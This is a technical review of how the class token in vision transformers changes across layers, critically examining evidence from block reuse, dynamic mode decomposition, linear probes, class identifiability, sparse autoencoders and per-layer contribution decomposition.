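In a stronger test, they trained a model called Raptor to reproduce DINOv2-Base's states at every layer with only two, three or four distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, used one block for all 12 layers and trained it to match only DINOv2's final features. Another version used the same attention step at every layer but mixed eight MLPs in proportions that depended on depth.

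| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2-Base | 12 | 84.5% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 4 | 83.2% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 3 | 83.0% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 2 | 81.2% |
| Bulat and colleagues, single MLP | 1 | 79.4% |
| Bulat and colleagues, eight mixed MLPs | 1 | 83.9% |

Two blocks retain 96% of the original accuracy, but the much smaller DINOv2-Small reaches an accuracy of 80.9%. A single block comes within two points of the two-block model, so most of that accuracy doesn't depend on having separate phases. Raptor's blocks also take the current depth as an input and rescale their updates accordingly, so a reused block doesn't do exactly the same thing each time. In smaller experiments, the same method reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones, which suggests that some of the regularity comes from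 the architecture.

The version with eight MLPs offers some support for phases. Between the first layer and the last, the largest weight moves from one MLP to another only a few times. This divides the layers into stretches that resemble Raptor's groups, although nothing in the training specified them. But the mixing proportions come from a small network whose only input is depth, and such a network favours gradual changes and therefore unbroken stretches.

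Jacobs and colleagues evaluated with a classifier that received both the class token and the average of the patch tokens, and Bulat and colleagues followed the same protocol, so none of these accuracies measures the class token alone. The block-reuse results are evidence about the whole network.

### Long memory and a sharp turn

Jacobs and colleagues also conclude that the class token has the "longest memory" of the three kinds of token, which seems hard to reconcile with a sharp turn near the end. They used dynamic mode decomposition, which fits one matrix $A$ to a token's entire path, so that $\hat x_{\ell+1} \approx A \hat x_\ell$ at every layer. Each eigenvalue of $A$ is the factor by which one component of the state grows or shrinks per layer. After 40 layers, a component with eigenvalue 0.99 keeps 67% of its size, while one with eigenvalue 0.9 keeps 1.5%. They based their conclusion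 on the class token's eigenvalues, which were the closest to +1 of the three kinds.

The two findings may be compatible because a single matrix has to describe all the layers at once. If the class token changes slowly in most layers, the best fit can have eigenvalues near +1, with a turn in a few late layers appearing mainly as error. The class token's path also spreads over more directions than those of the other tokens, as we would expect if it turned in a new direction in the late layers.

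The fit may also exaggerate the memory, because it has no constant term. *Centering Data Improves the Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Hirsh, Harris and colleagues, 2019) showed that omitting the constant term can give the wrong eigenvalues when a system moves around a point other than zero, and that subtracting the average from the data is equivalent to including the term. For example, if a number starts at 8 and each step halves it and then adds 5, the sequence is 8, 9, 9.5, 9.75, 9.875. The distance from 10 halves at each step, so the correct eigenvalue is 0.5. A fit without a constant term gives 1.05, while subtracting the averages first gives exactly 0.5.

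With several dimensions, the method can sometimes assign the constant part its own eigenvalue of 1 and estimate the others correctly. Even then, an eigenvalue near +1 may only reflect a component that stays the same across layers, possibly one that all images share, so it isn't evidence that the class token retains early information about a particular image.

### Similarity, accuracy and centrality in three classifiers

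*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) proposes a different set of phases, based on ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, which have 12 layers each, and ViT-L/16, which has 24. In this account, the similarity between tokens falls steeply at first, stays low for a long plateau, and rises again in the last few layers.

Krishna Kumar measures patch tokens rather than the class token, taking the average cosine similarity between pairs from the same image before and after subtracting that image's average patch token. This differs from subtracting an average over images because it removes whatever an image's patches have in common, including any image-level information they share.

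It also leaves little room for the result to vary. Once the average is gone, the $N$ remaining vectors $d_i$ add up to zero:

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} d_i \cdot d_j$$

If the patch tokens all have the same length after their mean is subtracted, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/(N − 1), or about −0.005 for 196 patches, however the tokens are arranged. Only unequal lengths can change this average. For example, a few very long tokens shift the mean towards themselves, so subtracting it leaves the other tokens pointing partly in the opposite direction, which raises the cosines between them.

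The table gives figures for ViT-B/16, with the layers numbered from 1 to 12.

| Layer | Patch similarity | After subtracting the image's average | Class-token probe accuracy | Class-token centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.000 | 2.3% | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.247 | −0.003 | 11.2% | 0.310 |
| 4 | 0.224 | −0.004 | 23.9% | 0.273 |
| 6 | 0.235 | 0.004 | 32.9% | 0.147 |
| 8 | 0.232 | 0.012 | 48.9% | 0.053 |
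| 9 | 0.254 | 0.011 | 60.4% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.012 | 72.4% | 0.005 |
| 11 | 0.462 | 0.011 | 81.3% | 0.004 |
| 12 | 0.686 | 0.005 | 84.2% | 0.004 |

In this 12-layer model, the uncorrected similarity rises at the end, as it does in the other two models, but the corrected similarity, on which Krishna Kumar bases the three phases, stays near zero throughout. The paper therefore lists a plateau of 12 layers, which leaves none for the rise the model is also supposed to have. In ViT-S/16, the corrected similarity peaks at 0.084 after layer 7 and then falls. ViT-L/16 is the only model whose corrected similarity rises late, reaching 0.119 after layer 22 of 24.

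The initial fall in similarity happens before the first layer. In ViT-B/16, adding the position embeddings reduces the uncorrected similarity from 0.540 to 0.210. Krishna Kumar argues that this fall is useful, because removing the position embeddings from the trained models brought accuracy close to chance. But a model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained without position embeddings was only about three points less accurate. The drop in accuracy after removal may only show that a trained model depends on the kind of input it received in training.

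Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's frozen states, give more information about the class token. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near the chance level of 0.1%. With the correct labels, accuracy grew fastest in layers 8 to 10, by 11 to 12 points per layer, and the last layer added only 2.9 points. The paper's summary puts the total gain for ViT-B/16 at 34.1 points, but the layer-by-layer figures give a total of 81.9.

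Accuracy rose from 2.3% to 32.9% between layers 1 and 6. Raghu and colleagues found that another ViT-B/16 mostly carried its class token forward unchanged in this first half of the network. If the two models behave alike, small updates were enough to add a lot of class information.

Krishna Kumar draws a more radical conclusion from centrality, which falls from 0.502 to 0.004 in ViT-B/16. The paper argues that better models increasingly bypass the class token and rely on "distributed consensus" among the patches. Centrality treats attention weights as the probabilities of a random walk, in which each step goes from a token to one of the tokens it attends to. The class token's centrality is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. If every patch gives the class token a share $c$ of its attention, and the class token gives itself a share $s$, then

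$$\text{centrality} = \frac{c}{c + 1 - s}$$

Centrality is high when the patches draw heavily on the class token, and it falls when the class token draws more on the patches. With $c$ fixed at 0.1, reducing $s$ from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers centrality from 0.5 to 0.1, although the class token takes in far more from the image. We might therefore expect a low value from a token that collects information. The value isn't unusually low either, since an equal share among 197 tokens would be 0.005. In a standard classifier, the prediction depends only on the final class token, so the model can't bypass it altogether.

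The link to performance is also weak. ViT-L/16 has the highest final probe accuracy, 85.5%, but its centrality of 0.010 is more than twice that of ViT-B/16. By "better", Krishna Kumar mainly means that the final representations of different classes are more evenly spread out, and ViT-B/16 does best on that measure. Krishna Kumar also interprets a jump in ViT-L/16's centrality, to 0.049 at layer 21 of 24, as a sign of instability, but the model's probe accuracy rises most at that layer, by 9.0 points. The evidence comes from three pretrained models with no changes to their training, so it is correlational, as Krishna Kumar acknowledges.

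### From the rate of change to the content

A large change doesn't necessarily add content. If a layer applied the same 90-degree rotation to every class token, angular speed would be very high, but a linear probe trained on the rotated tokens could be as accurate as one trained on the originals.

A small change to the class token can also change the model's prediction. Suppose a classifier chooses between cat and dog by the sign of the token's second entry, and the token is (10, 0.1). Adding an update of (0, −0.2) gives (10, −0.1), which reverses the prediction even though the token's norm is about 50 times the update's and the token turns by only about one degree.

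The rate of change is most useful to the three-stage account as evidence about the late layers. The class token changes markedly near the output in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, which fits the claim that its final state differs from the earlier ones. The measurements don't establish that the training task causes this change. They are even weaker evidence about the first stage, because the class token could change slowly in the early layers whether it holds local content, global content or hardly any content.

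These results also don't support three stages over some other number. The norm ratio divides ViT-B/16 into two halves, and max-cut produces as many groups as the researchers request. Probe accuracy for ViT-B/16 rises at every layer, and there is no depth at which one kind of content clearly replaces another.

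## What can be read from the class token at each depth

In the three-stage account, the class token is semantic at middle depth and task-relevant at the end. Here, a token is semantic if it contains information about objects and categories in any form, and task-relevant if that information is in the form the model's readout uses. For example, a token that separates cats from dogs along a direction the final classifier doesn't use is semantic but not yet task-relevant.

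To test for semantic information, researchers usually run labelled images through the frozen model and train a linear probe on the class token after each layer. After layer $\ell$, the probe gives class $c$ the score

$$s_c = w_{\ell,c} \cdot z_\ell^0 + b_{\ell,c}$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. Every layer gets its own weights $w$ and offsets $b$, which for ViT-Base and 1,000 classes come to 769,000 numbers. Accuracy on new images then measures how much class information a linear classifier can extract at that depth.

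To test for task-relevant information, researchers skip the remaining layers and apply the model's own final classifier to the intermediate state:

$$p_\ell = W_{\text{class}}\, z_\ell^0$$

Applying a model's own classifier to the class token at each layer needs no extra training, so the classifier isn't adapted to each layer. The method works only for models that already have a classifier, which excludes DINOv2 and MAE after pre-training alone.

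### Class identifiability

Vilas and colleagues scored the final classifier's output by rank. If $k$ classes score higher than the correct one, and there are $|C|$ classes in total, the class identifiability is

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

If the correct class ranks 50th out of 1,000, 49 classes rank above it and it scores 1 − 49/1,000 = 0.951. Top-1 accuracy counts only first places, so it is the same whether the correct class ranks 50th or last.

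| Place of the correct class | Class identifiability | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | Right |
| 2nd | 0.999 | Wrong |
| 50th | 0.951 | Wrong |
| 500th | 0.501 | Wrong |
| 1,000th | 0.001 | Wrong |

A random ordering gives an average of about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. For top-1 accuracy, chance is 0.1%.

Vilas and colleagues measured seven variants of the vision transformer. Three were the standard models ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the 24-layer ViT-L/16. The others were a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, one pre-trained with better labels, one with an extra module that aligns every token's intermediate states with the classes, and one that uses average pooling instead of a class token. They used five random validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet whose annotations mark which pixels belong to the object.

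Average identifiability rose over the layers in every variant for both class and patch tokens, although the patch tokens' scores varied more. By the last layer, the correct class ranked first for between 52% and 90% of patch tokens, depending on the variant. In a standard model, training applies the final classifier only to the class token, so the rise isn't specific to the token that the classifier reads.

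*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports the ImageNet accuracy of linear probes at each layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14. In the middle layers, accuracy was lower for the class token than for the average of the ordinary patch tokens. The class token had higher accuracy only in the final layers.

### High rank, low accuracy

*Lab Note*, a blog post from January 2026, compares both scores for the class token of a ViT-B/16. At layer 5 of 12, accuracy was around 10%, while identifiability was already about 95%. The correct class rarely ranked first at this depth but often ranked near the top.

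A class token can have high identifiability and low accuracy if it encodes the broad category but not the exact class. For example, about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Suppose the token encodes "dog" but not the breed, so the correct breed is equally likely to rank anywhere in the first 120 places. On average, 59.5 classes would rank above it, giving an identifiability of 0.94, but accuracy would be below 1%.

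An average of 95% can also occur when results differ greatly between images. If the correct class ranked 6th for 90% of images and 451st for the other 10%, the average would be 95.05%, even though the ranking would be close to chance for that 10%.

The depth at which the token "becomes semantic" therefore depends on the score used. In this ViT-B/16, identifiability has risen most of the way to its final value before the halfway point, while nearly all of the gain in accuracy is still to come.

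### Why the final classifier reads early layers badly

*Lab Note* also reports linear probes trained separately for each layer of the same model. At intermediate depths, these probes were much more accurate than the model's final classifier applied at the same depths. The token therefore contained class information that a linear classifier could extract, but the final classifier's directions or thresholds were wrong for those layers.

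In a two-dimensional example, a final classifier outputs "cat" when the class token's first entry is positive and "dog" when it is negative. This classifier could fail on the class token from an earlier layer in at least two ways.

| Early tokens | Final classifier | Trained probe | Final classifier after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats (0.1, 1), dogs (0.1, −1) | "Cat" every time | Always right | Still fails |
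| Cats (4, 0), dogs (2, 0) | "Cat" every time | Always right | Always right |

In the first row, the difference between cats and dogs lies along the second entry, and later layers would have to move it to the first. In the second row, the difference already lies along the first entry, but a component common to all images pushes every token over the threshold. The shared component discussed in the previous section could have this effect in a real model by giving the same few classes high scores for every image. Subtracting each layer's average class token before applying the final classifier would help distinguish the two cases.

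Either way, the format of the information changes with depth. In both rows, later layers could raise the final classifier's accuracy from 50% to 100% without adding any information about the animal.

Some gap between the probe and the final classifier is expected even without a change of format. The final classifier is one of the linear classifiers that a probe could learn, so a probe with enough training data should do at least as well. The evidence for a change of format is that the gap is large at intermediate depths, while the final classifier works well on the last layer, which it was trained on.

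CLIP has a similar problem with its final projection, which maps the image representation into a space shared with text. CLIP learns this projection only for the last layer, and applying it to earlier layers can make classification much worse (Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues, 2026, *Vertical Fusion*).

### Objections to probes

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may compute some of what researchers attribute to the layer. Suppose the class token represents fur, whiskers and pointed ears separately. A linear probe can add these features up and output "cat", even though the token doesn't represent cats as such. A nonlinear probe can also compute combinations that no weighted sum could produce.

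Linear probes can also learn arbitrary groupings. Suppose 1,000 classes are divided into two groups by coin toss, and each class is represented by its average class token in ViT-Base. A linear classifier has 769 adjustable numbers, one per dimension plus an offset. If the 1,000 points have no special arrangement, that is enough to separate the two groups exactly for almost any such division.

A control task measures how much this matters. Suppose a probe distinguishes animals from objects with 95% accuracy. The researcher then randomly divides the same classes into two groups and trains the same kind of probe to distinguish them. If that probe reaches 92% on new images, most of the first probe's success required only that the classes be distinguishable, and the token need not have anything like an "animal" direction. If it reaches 55%, the first probe's 95% is much better evidence that the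 token has such a direction.

This is a stricter check than shuffling the labels image by image, as Krishna Kumar did. Labels shuffled that way follow no rule, so no probe, however powerful, can predict them for new images. Accuracy at chance shows that the test is free of errors such as overlap between training and test images, but it gives little information about the probe's strength.

Another objection is that many probing results lack a baseline from an untrained model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that without a precise target, even a well-designed measure may confirm structure no more meaningful than that of a random baseline. Before the first layer, the class token is the same for every image, so every probe performs at chance. After one layer with random weights, it is a mixture of patch contents, and a probe can use the colour of that mixture, for example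 to favour "ship" over "toaster" when it is mostly blue. Some of the 2.3% accuracy that Krishna Kumar found after layer 1, which is 23 times chance, might therefore be available without training the model. Vilas and colleagues included this baseline and marked the layers where identifiability was higher than in a randomly initialised model.

Probes are also limited by the labels the researcher chooses. A probe for ImageNet classes can't detect information about lighting or the number of objects, and a probe for "boat" may succeed by detecting water. Vilas and colleagues found evidence of this confusion in ViT-B/32. When they removed all patches that showed the object, 38.7% of the remaining background patch tokens still ranked the correct class first in the last layer, compared with 56.2% before. The confusion affects the final classifier as much as a trained probe, so neither method separates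 information about the object from information about its usual surroundings.

Vilas and colleagues object that probes can pick up information that the model doesn't use. To test this, they trained a probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. In some inner layers, the probes were more accurate than the final classifier. The researchers then removed patch tokens in order of their probe scores and found that the scores didn't significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's classification. A method based on the final classifier predicted this better.

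The two scores measure different things, though. The probe scores measured how much class information a patch token contained. The alternative used gradients to estimate how much the class token would gain by attending to that patch, which is much closer to what the removal test measures. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the gradients rather than the classifier. The result still fits the narrower conclusion of Joshi and colleagues that a successful probe shows that a state is associated with a label, but not whether the model uses that association.

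### Domain information in the starting vector

The class token's starting vector is the same for every image, so it contains no information about individual images for a probe to detect, but it can reflect the kind of images in the training set. Zou, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the CLS Token for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, trained a vision transformer on ordinary photographs and tested it on crop diseases, satellite pictures, skin lesions and chest X-rays. In each test, the model had one labelled example for each of five classes.

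Replacing the class token's trained starting vector with a random one raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 52.8%. The gain was 1.3 points for crop diseases and 0.9 for satellite pictures, but there was hardly any for the medical images. The model did worse on photographs like those it was trained on. Zou and colleagues concluded that the vector had absorbed information about its training domain. In support of this, a measure of similarity between the model's features for images from that domain and from the new ones rose after the replacement.

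At the input, the class token's starting vector was most similar to patch tokens from smooth, blurry regions. Removing fine detail from the images increased the similarity. The vector resembles the low-frequency content of images, meaning gradual changes in colour and brightness.

*Lab Note* summarises this by saying that class tokens tend to encode low-frequency information about images. But the similarity map compares patches with the class token's starting vector, which is the same for every image, so it can't show what information the token has gathered from a particular image. It also doesn't show where the token attends in the first layer, because attention compares the vectors only after the query and key matrices have transformed them. The result is therefore not evidence that class tokens in early layers hold coarse or local summaries.

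The effect also depended on where the token entered the network. When Zou and colleagues inserted the class token at the third block instead of the first, replacing the trained vector with a random one lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points. *CASP* (2026) builds on their finding by adding a learned correction, meant to cancel the domain information, to the class token before the first layer.

### Is the last layer the best one to read?

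If the late layers fit the class token to the training task, they might discard information that other tasks need. An intermediate layer would then be better for those tasks, even if the last layer is best for the training task.

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a 50-layer model trained, like CLIP, to match images with captions. With the model frozen, performance on most language and spatial tasks peaked before the last layer and then fell quickly. They also connected a language model to three different layers and trained the combination on questions and captions.

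| Layer read, of 50 | Questions about text in images | Captioning | Questions about images | Questions about video | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| 50 | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 75.9 |

Almost all of layer 47's advantage over the last layer comes from reading text in images, including charts and documents. The last layer is slightly better at captioning, the task closest to what the model was originally trained on. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the final layers act as a decoder that builds the global representation for caption matching. However, these tests use all the tokens, so the detail lost in the last layers may have been in the patch tokens and never in the class token.

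Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, probed the class token at every layer of an 86-million-parameter ViT pre-trained on ImageNet. The late layers did well on flowers and small everyday photographs. On images with altered contrast or added noise, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, the last layer was the best on all of them.

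They attribute the decline to distribution shift, the difference between the pre-training images and the new ones. But they didn't measure that shift directly. They ordered the datasets by how well the fine-tuned model did on them, which also depends on how hard the images are to classify. Fine-tuning doesn't isolate the cause either, because it trains the last layer directly on the labels the probe must predict.

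In a larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on clean images and tested them on increasingly corrupted versions of the same dataset. As the corruption grew, the best-performing probes came from earlier layers. Because the classes and training images stayed the same, this is stronger evidence that intermediate layers handle distribution shift better.

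Across the follow-up's 15 models and 18 datasets, the best place to read was still most often in the last layer, usually in the wide hidden state inside its MLP rather than at the layer's output. That hidden state gives a probe about four times as many numbers to work with. The gain from choosing the best place was larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but there is little room for improvement on a dataset where the standard probe already scores 99%. The probes read averaged patch tokens and left out the class token, so the study doesn't show where the class token is best read.

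The most direct evidence for DINOv2's class token comes from *Vertical Fusion*, in which Di Salvo and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe on the token at each of the base model's 12 layers, for 16 datasets. They emphasise that earlier layers correctly classify between 18% and 76% of the images that the last layer gets wrong. But their error counts imply that, to within rounding, the last layer was as accurate as the best single layer on every dataset.

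The recovery figures also need a chance baseline, because an error counts as recovered if any of the 11 earlier probes is right. When there are few classes, some probes will be right by luck. Eleven independent random guesses among ten classes would include the correct one with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69%.

| Dataset | Classes | Last-layer errors that an earlier probe gets right | Expected from 11 random guesses |
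|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 2 | 69% | 99.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 67% | 69% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 69% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 18% | 1% |

Real probes often make the same mistakes, so they don't behave like random guesses. Still, the highest recovery rates are the least impressive, and ImageNet's 18% is the best evidence that earlier class tokens contain information the last probe misses. Most of that information is in the layers near the end. The layer 11 probe alone corrects 1,356 of the last probe's 10,971 errors, while the layer 6 probe corrects 15.

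Combining layers can help even when no earlier layer beats the last one. Di Salvo and colleagues' method for merging all 12 class tokens raised average accuracy from 89.5% to 91.4%, but it used a much larger trained network than the single-layer probes, which may explain some of the gain. *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, by Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, cites an earlier result from DINOv2 in which joining the class tokens of the last four layers outperformed using only one.

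Texture information doesn't seem to give way to category information in later layers, although the three-stage account, which places texture early, would suggest that it does. One of the 16 datasets consists of texture categories such as "striped" and "bubbly", and there too no layer was more accurate than the last. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compares an early, a middle and a late layer in several kinds of network, and likewise found that texture probes did best at the late layer in every model but one. The exception was iGPT, which is trained to generate images pixel by pixel and did best at the middle layer. Simple texture information may well be present early too, since naming a texture takes more than detecting it.

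## Which features the class token carries, and which layers and patches wrote them

A probe detects only the properties its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that avoids this limit by learning a dictionary of features from a model's internal states without labels. Researchers decide afterwards what each feature represents.

Every layer adds its updates to the class token, so simple algebra can split the token's final state into contributions from individual layers, attention heads and patches. These contributions help trace where the token got its features.

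### Learning a dictionary of features

Let $z$ be a token's state after some layer, a vector of 768 numbers in ViT-Base. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list of activations, $f$, and uses them to rebuild the state:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(z - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat z = W_D f + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_D$ is the vector of one feature, and the activation $f_i$ is the amount of that vector in the rebuilt state, $\hat z$. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used 49,152 features for CLIP's ViT-B/16, 64 times the model's width.

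With so many features, there are countless ways to rebuild a state. Training favours those that need little activation, by minimising

$$\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers call the number of active features the state's L0. If an autoencoder rebuilds a state as $b$ plus 2.1 times a "green" vector plus 0.8 times a "round" vector, the L0 is 2.

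The features have no names, so Lim and colleagues interpreted each one by looking at the images that activated it most. One feature, for instance, responded to the printed word "MILK".

### How many features are active at each depth

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) counted active features in CLIP's ViT-B/32. Patch tokens had 300 to 700. The class token's counts in the early layers were closer to the average of 20 to 50 for words in the language model GPT-2, then rose around layers 6 and 7 (of 12, numbered from 0).

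This is some of the clearest evidence that the class token changes at middle depth. Describing the token probably takes few features early on, because it starts out the same for every image, and more once it varies from image to image.

But L0 also depends on the vector's length. When the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the best activation for a feature is $x - \lambda/2$, where $x$ is the state's component along that feature, or zero if $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With λ = 2, a state with components 3 and 1.5 activates both features. Halving the state keeps its direction but reduces the components to 1.5 and 0.75, so only the first feature activates. Joseph and colleagues link the class token's low L0 in the first layer to its low norm, so part of the later rise could come from a longer vector.

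The choice of λ affects the count even more. Lim and colleagues trained several autoencoders on class tokens from CLIP's ViT-L/14. The average number of features a token activated fell from 17,571 with λ at 0 to 29 at 0.00008 and about 6 at 0.0008. Counts are therefore easiest to compare within one autoencoder. Joseph and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, so their evidence for a difference between class and patch tokens within a layer is stronger than their evidence for a rise from layer to layer.

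The number of active features also depends on which tokens the autoencoder was trained on. For layer 11 of 12 in ViT-B/16, an autoencoder that Lim and colleagues trained only on class tokens had an average L0 (the number of active features per token) of 25. One trained on all tokens had an average of 149, but 196 of every 197 tokens in that average are patches. A few dozen features can therefore describe the class token even near the output, if the autoencoder is trained only on class tokens.

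### From colours to objects

Most of the evidence about which kinds of features appear at each depth comes from patch tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the largest survey, in which researchers labelled 6,600 features, 200 per layer, from a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. They based each label on the images and patches that activated the feature most.

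Early features responded mainly to colours, lines and other patterns inside single patches. One detector for L-shaped corners fired when a corner was aligned with the patch grid but not when it was split across several patches. At layer 5, counting from 0, one feature responded to the foreheads of various animals, and object features became common in later layers. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than early or late ones, and some represented things like the space between two objects.

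Lim and colleagues saw a similar change in one patch of a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The patch's most active features were hard to interpret at layer 2 of 12, reflected a triangular shape at layers 5 and 8, and represented the bridge itself at layer 11.

Labels for individual neurons also progress from colours and textures in early layers to objects and animals in later ones, and later layers represent more concepts. But all tokens share a layer's neurons, so a neuron's label doesn't show that the class token contains the concept.

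The residual replacement model also links features from different layers into circuits, which are small sets of features that account for much of a prediction. One circuit explains how a supervised ViT-B/16 recognises a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. For each layer, it includes the three features with the greatest estimated effect on the class score. Most of its features in layers 0 to 5 respond to the colour green. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6, and features for round fruit appear by layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smith apples appears at layer 9 and persists to the last layer.

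This circuit averages every feature over the tokens, and the class token is at most one of 197. The whole sequence could therefore happen in the patch tokens, with the class token receiving only the final result in a late layer.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, took the class token's sparse features at each layer of CLIP for a picture of surfing and searched for training images with similar features. In the shallow layers, the matches shared general colours and layout with the picture. In the middle layers, they had similar arrangements of people and objects, and in the deepest layers, they showed surfing.

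Colours and layout are simple properties, but here they describe the whole image. The example fits an early mixture of low-level content from many parts of the image better than a summary of one small area. Still, it is a single image, and only the early patch tokens have good evidence of features that are local in both reach and content.

### Features that stay in place and features that move

A feature's label doesn't show how much of the image the feature depends on. A "dog" feature might respond to the whole animal or only to its fur. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) calls this the feature's information scope and measures it by shifting the image slightly.

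For each feature, they select the five images that activate it most and cut two crops from each, offset by one patch both horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but at a different position and with slightly different surroundings. A feature that depends only on a patch's content should respond at the same places in both. The contextual dependency score, or CDS, measures how far the response moves:

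$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ are maps of the feature's activation over the shared patches of image $m$, each scaled to add up to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance activation must move to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the length of the shared area's diagonal, 13√2 ≈ 18.4 patches for ViT-B/16. If all of a feature's activation moves five patches in every pair, its score is 5/18.4 = 0.27.

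For this model, Ro and colleagues treat features with scores up to 0.14 as local and the rest as global, which makes 7,247 of the 24,576 features global. The global features respond mostly to high-norm patch tokens, unusually long vectors that often appear in plain background. Their average activation was 83.5 on these tokens and 1.7 on other patches.

Ro and colleagues then subtracted one group at a time from the patch tokens and trained linear probes on what was left. The classification probes received the average of the patch tokens, while the segmentation probes, which assign a category to every part of the image, received the individual tokens.

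| CLIP model | Task | Original | Without local features | Without global features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Classification | 74.8 | 64.9 | 75.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Segmentation | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Classification | 80.8 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | Segmentation | 26.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | Classification | 80.7 | 82.9 | 82.1 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | Segmentation | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |

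Segmentation clearly depends on the local features. The classification results are less clear because removing either group raised accuracy in the model with larger images. Each figure is the best of five runs, so differences of less than a point mean little. Subtracting a group also leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the tokens, so the remaining accuracy doesn't come only from the other group.

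The score measures whether a feature's response stays in place, which can differ from how much of the image the response depends on. A feature that responded equally on every patch to the photograph's overall brightness would have the same flat map in both crops, so it would score 0 and count as local even though it depends on the whole image. A feature for wheels that belong to a bus also depends on a wide area, but its response could stay on the wheel.

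The score also can't classify the class token's features, because that token has no position to shift. Ro and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on patch tokens, and for CLIP only on those from the last layer. Their results are therefore evidence about the information in patch tokens near the output, but not about what the class token contains.

### What a dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder's features describe its reconstruction of the model's state, which differs from the actual state. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's tokens at layer 11 with the autoencoder's reconstructions, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.8%, so the reconstructions left out information that the model used.

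In the models that Ro and colleagues studied, the autoencoders failed to reproduce between 3% and 21.5% of the variance in the patch tokens. The residual replacement model keeps this error as a separate item in its circuits. In a circuit for detecting the left side of objects, the error from layer 2 was one of the items selected as important.

A dictionary isn't unique either. For example, two features, "green" with the vector (1, 0) and "apple" with the vector (0, 1), can rebuild the token (1, 1) with a total activation of 2. A single "green apple" feature with the vector (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41, so training may favour it if green apples are common. The token's L0 would then fall from 2 to 1, even though the token itself hadn't changed. Random starting values can affect which features training learns, so two runs on the same states can produce different dictionaries.

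Related features also overlap. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn that after one feature is removed, its concept can reappear through another. Broad trends, such as the increase in the share of object features with depth, are therefore more reliable than claims about a single feature or an exact count.

### Splitting the final class token

No dictionary is necessary to find out which part of the model wrote to the class token. Each layer's attention update is a sum over heads and source tokens, and the skip connection keeps everything added before. Applying the update from the first section layer after layer gives

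$$z_L^0 = z_0^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{j=0}^{N} a_j^{\ell,h}\, v_j^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell$$

The first term is the starting vector, and $m_\ell$ is the MLP's update to the class token in layer $\ell$. Each term in the triple sum is what one token adds through one head in one layer, and ViT-B/16 has 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 such terms. The equation omits bias terms, which add the same vectors for every image.

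The final LayerNorm can be applied to each term separately once we know σ, the standard deviation of the whole state, which is a single number for a given image. We subtract each term's own mean, divide by σ and multiply by the learned scale. The results add up to the normalised state, apart from the learned shift. A linear classifier then gives each term its own share of the class score.

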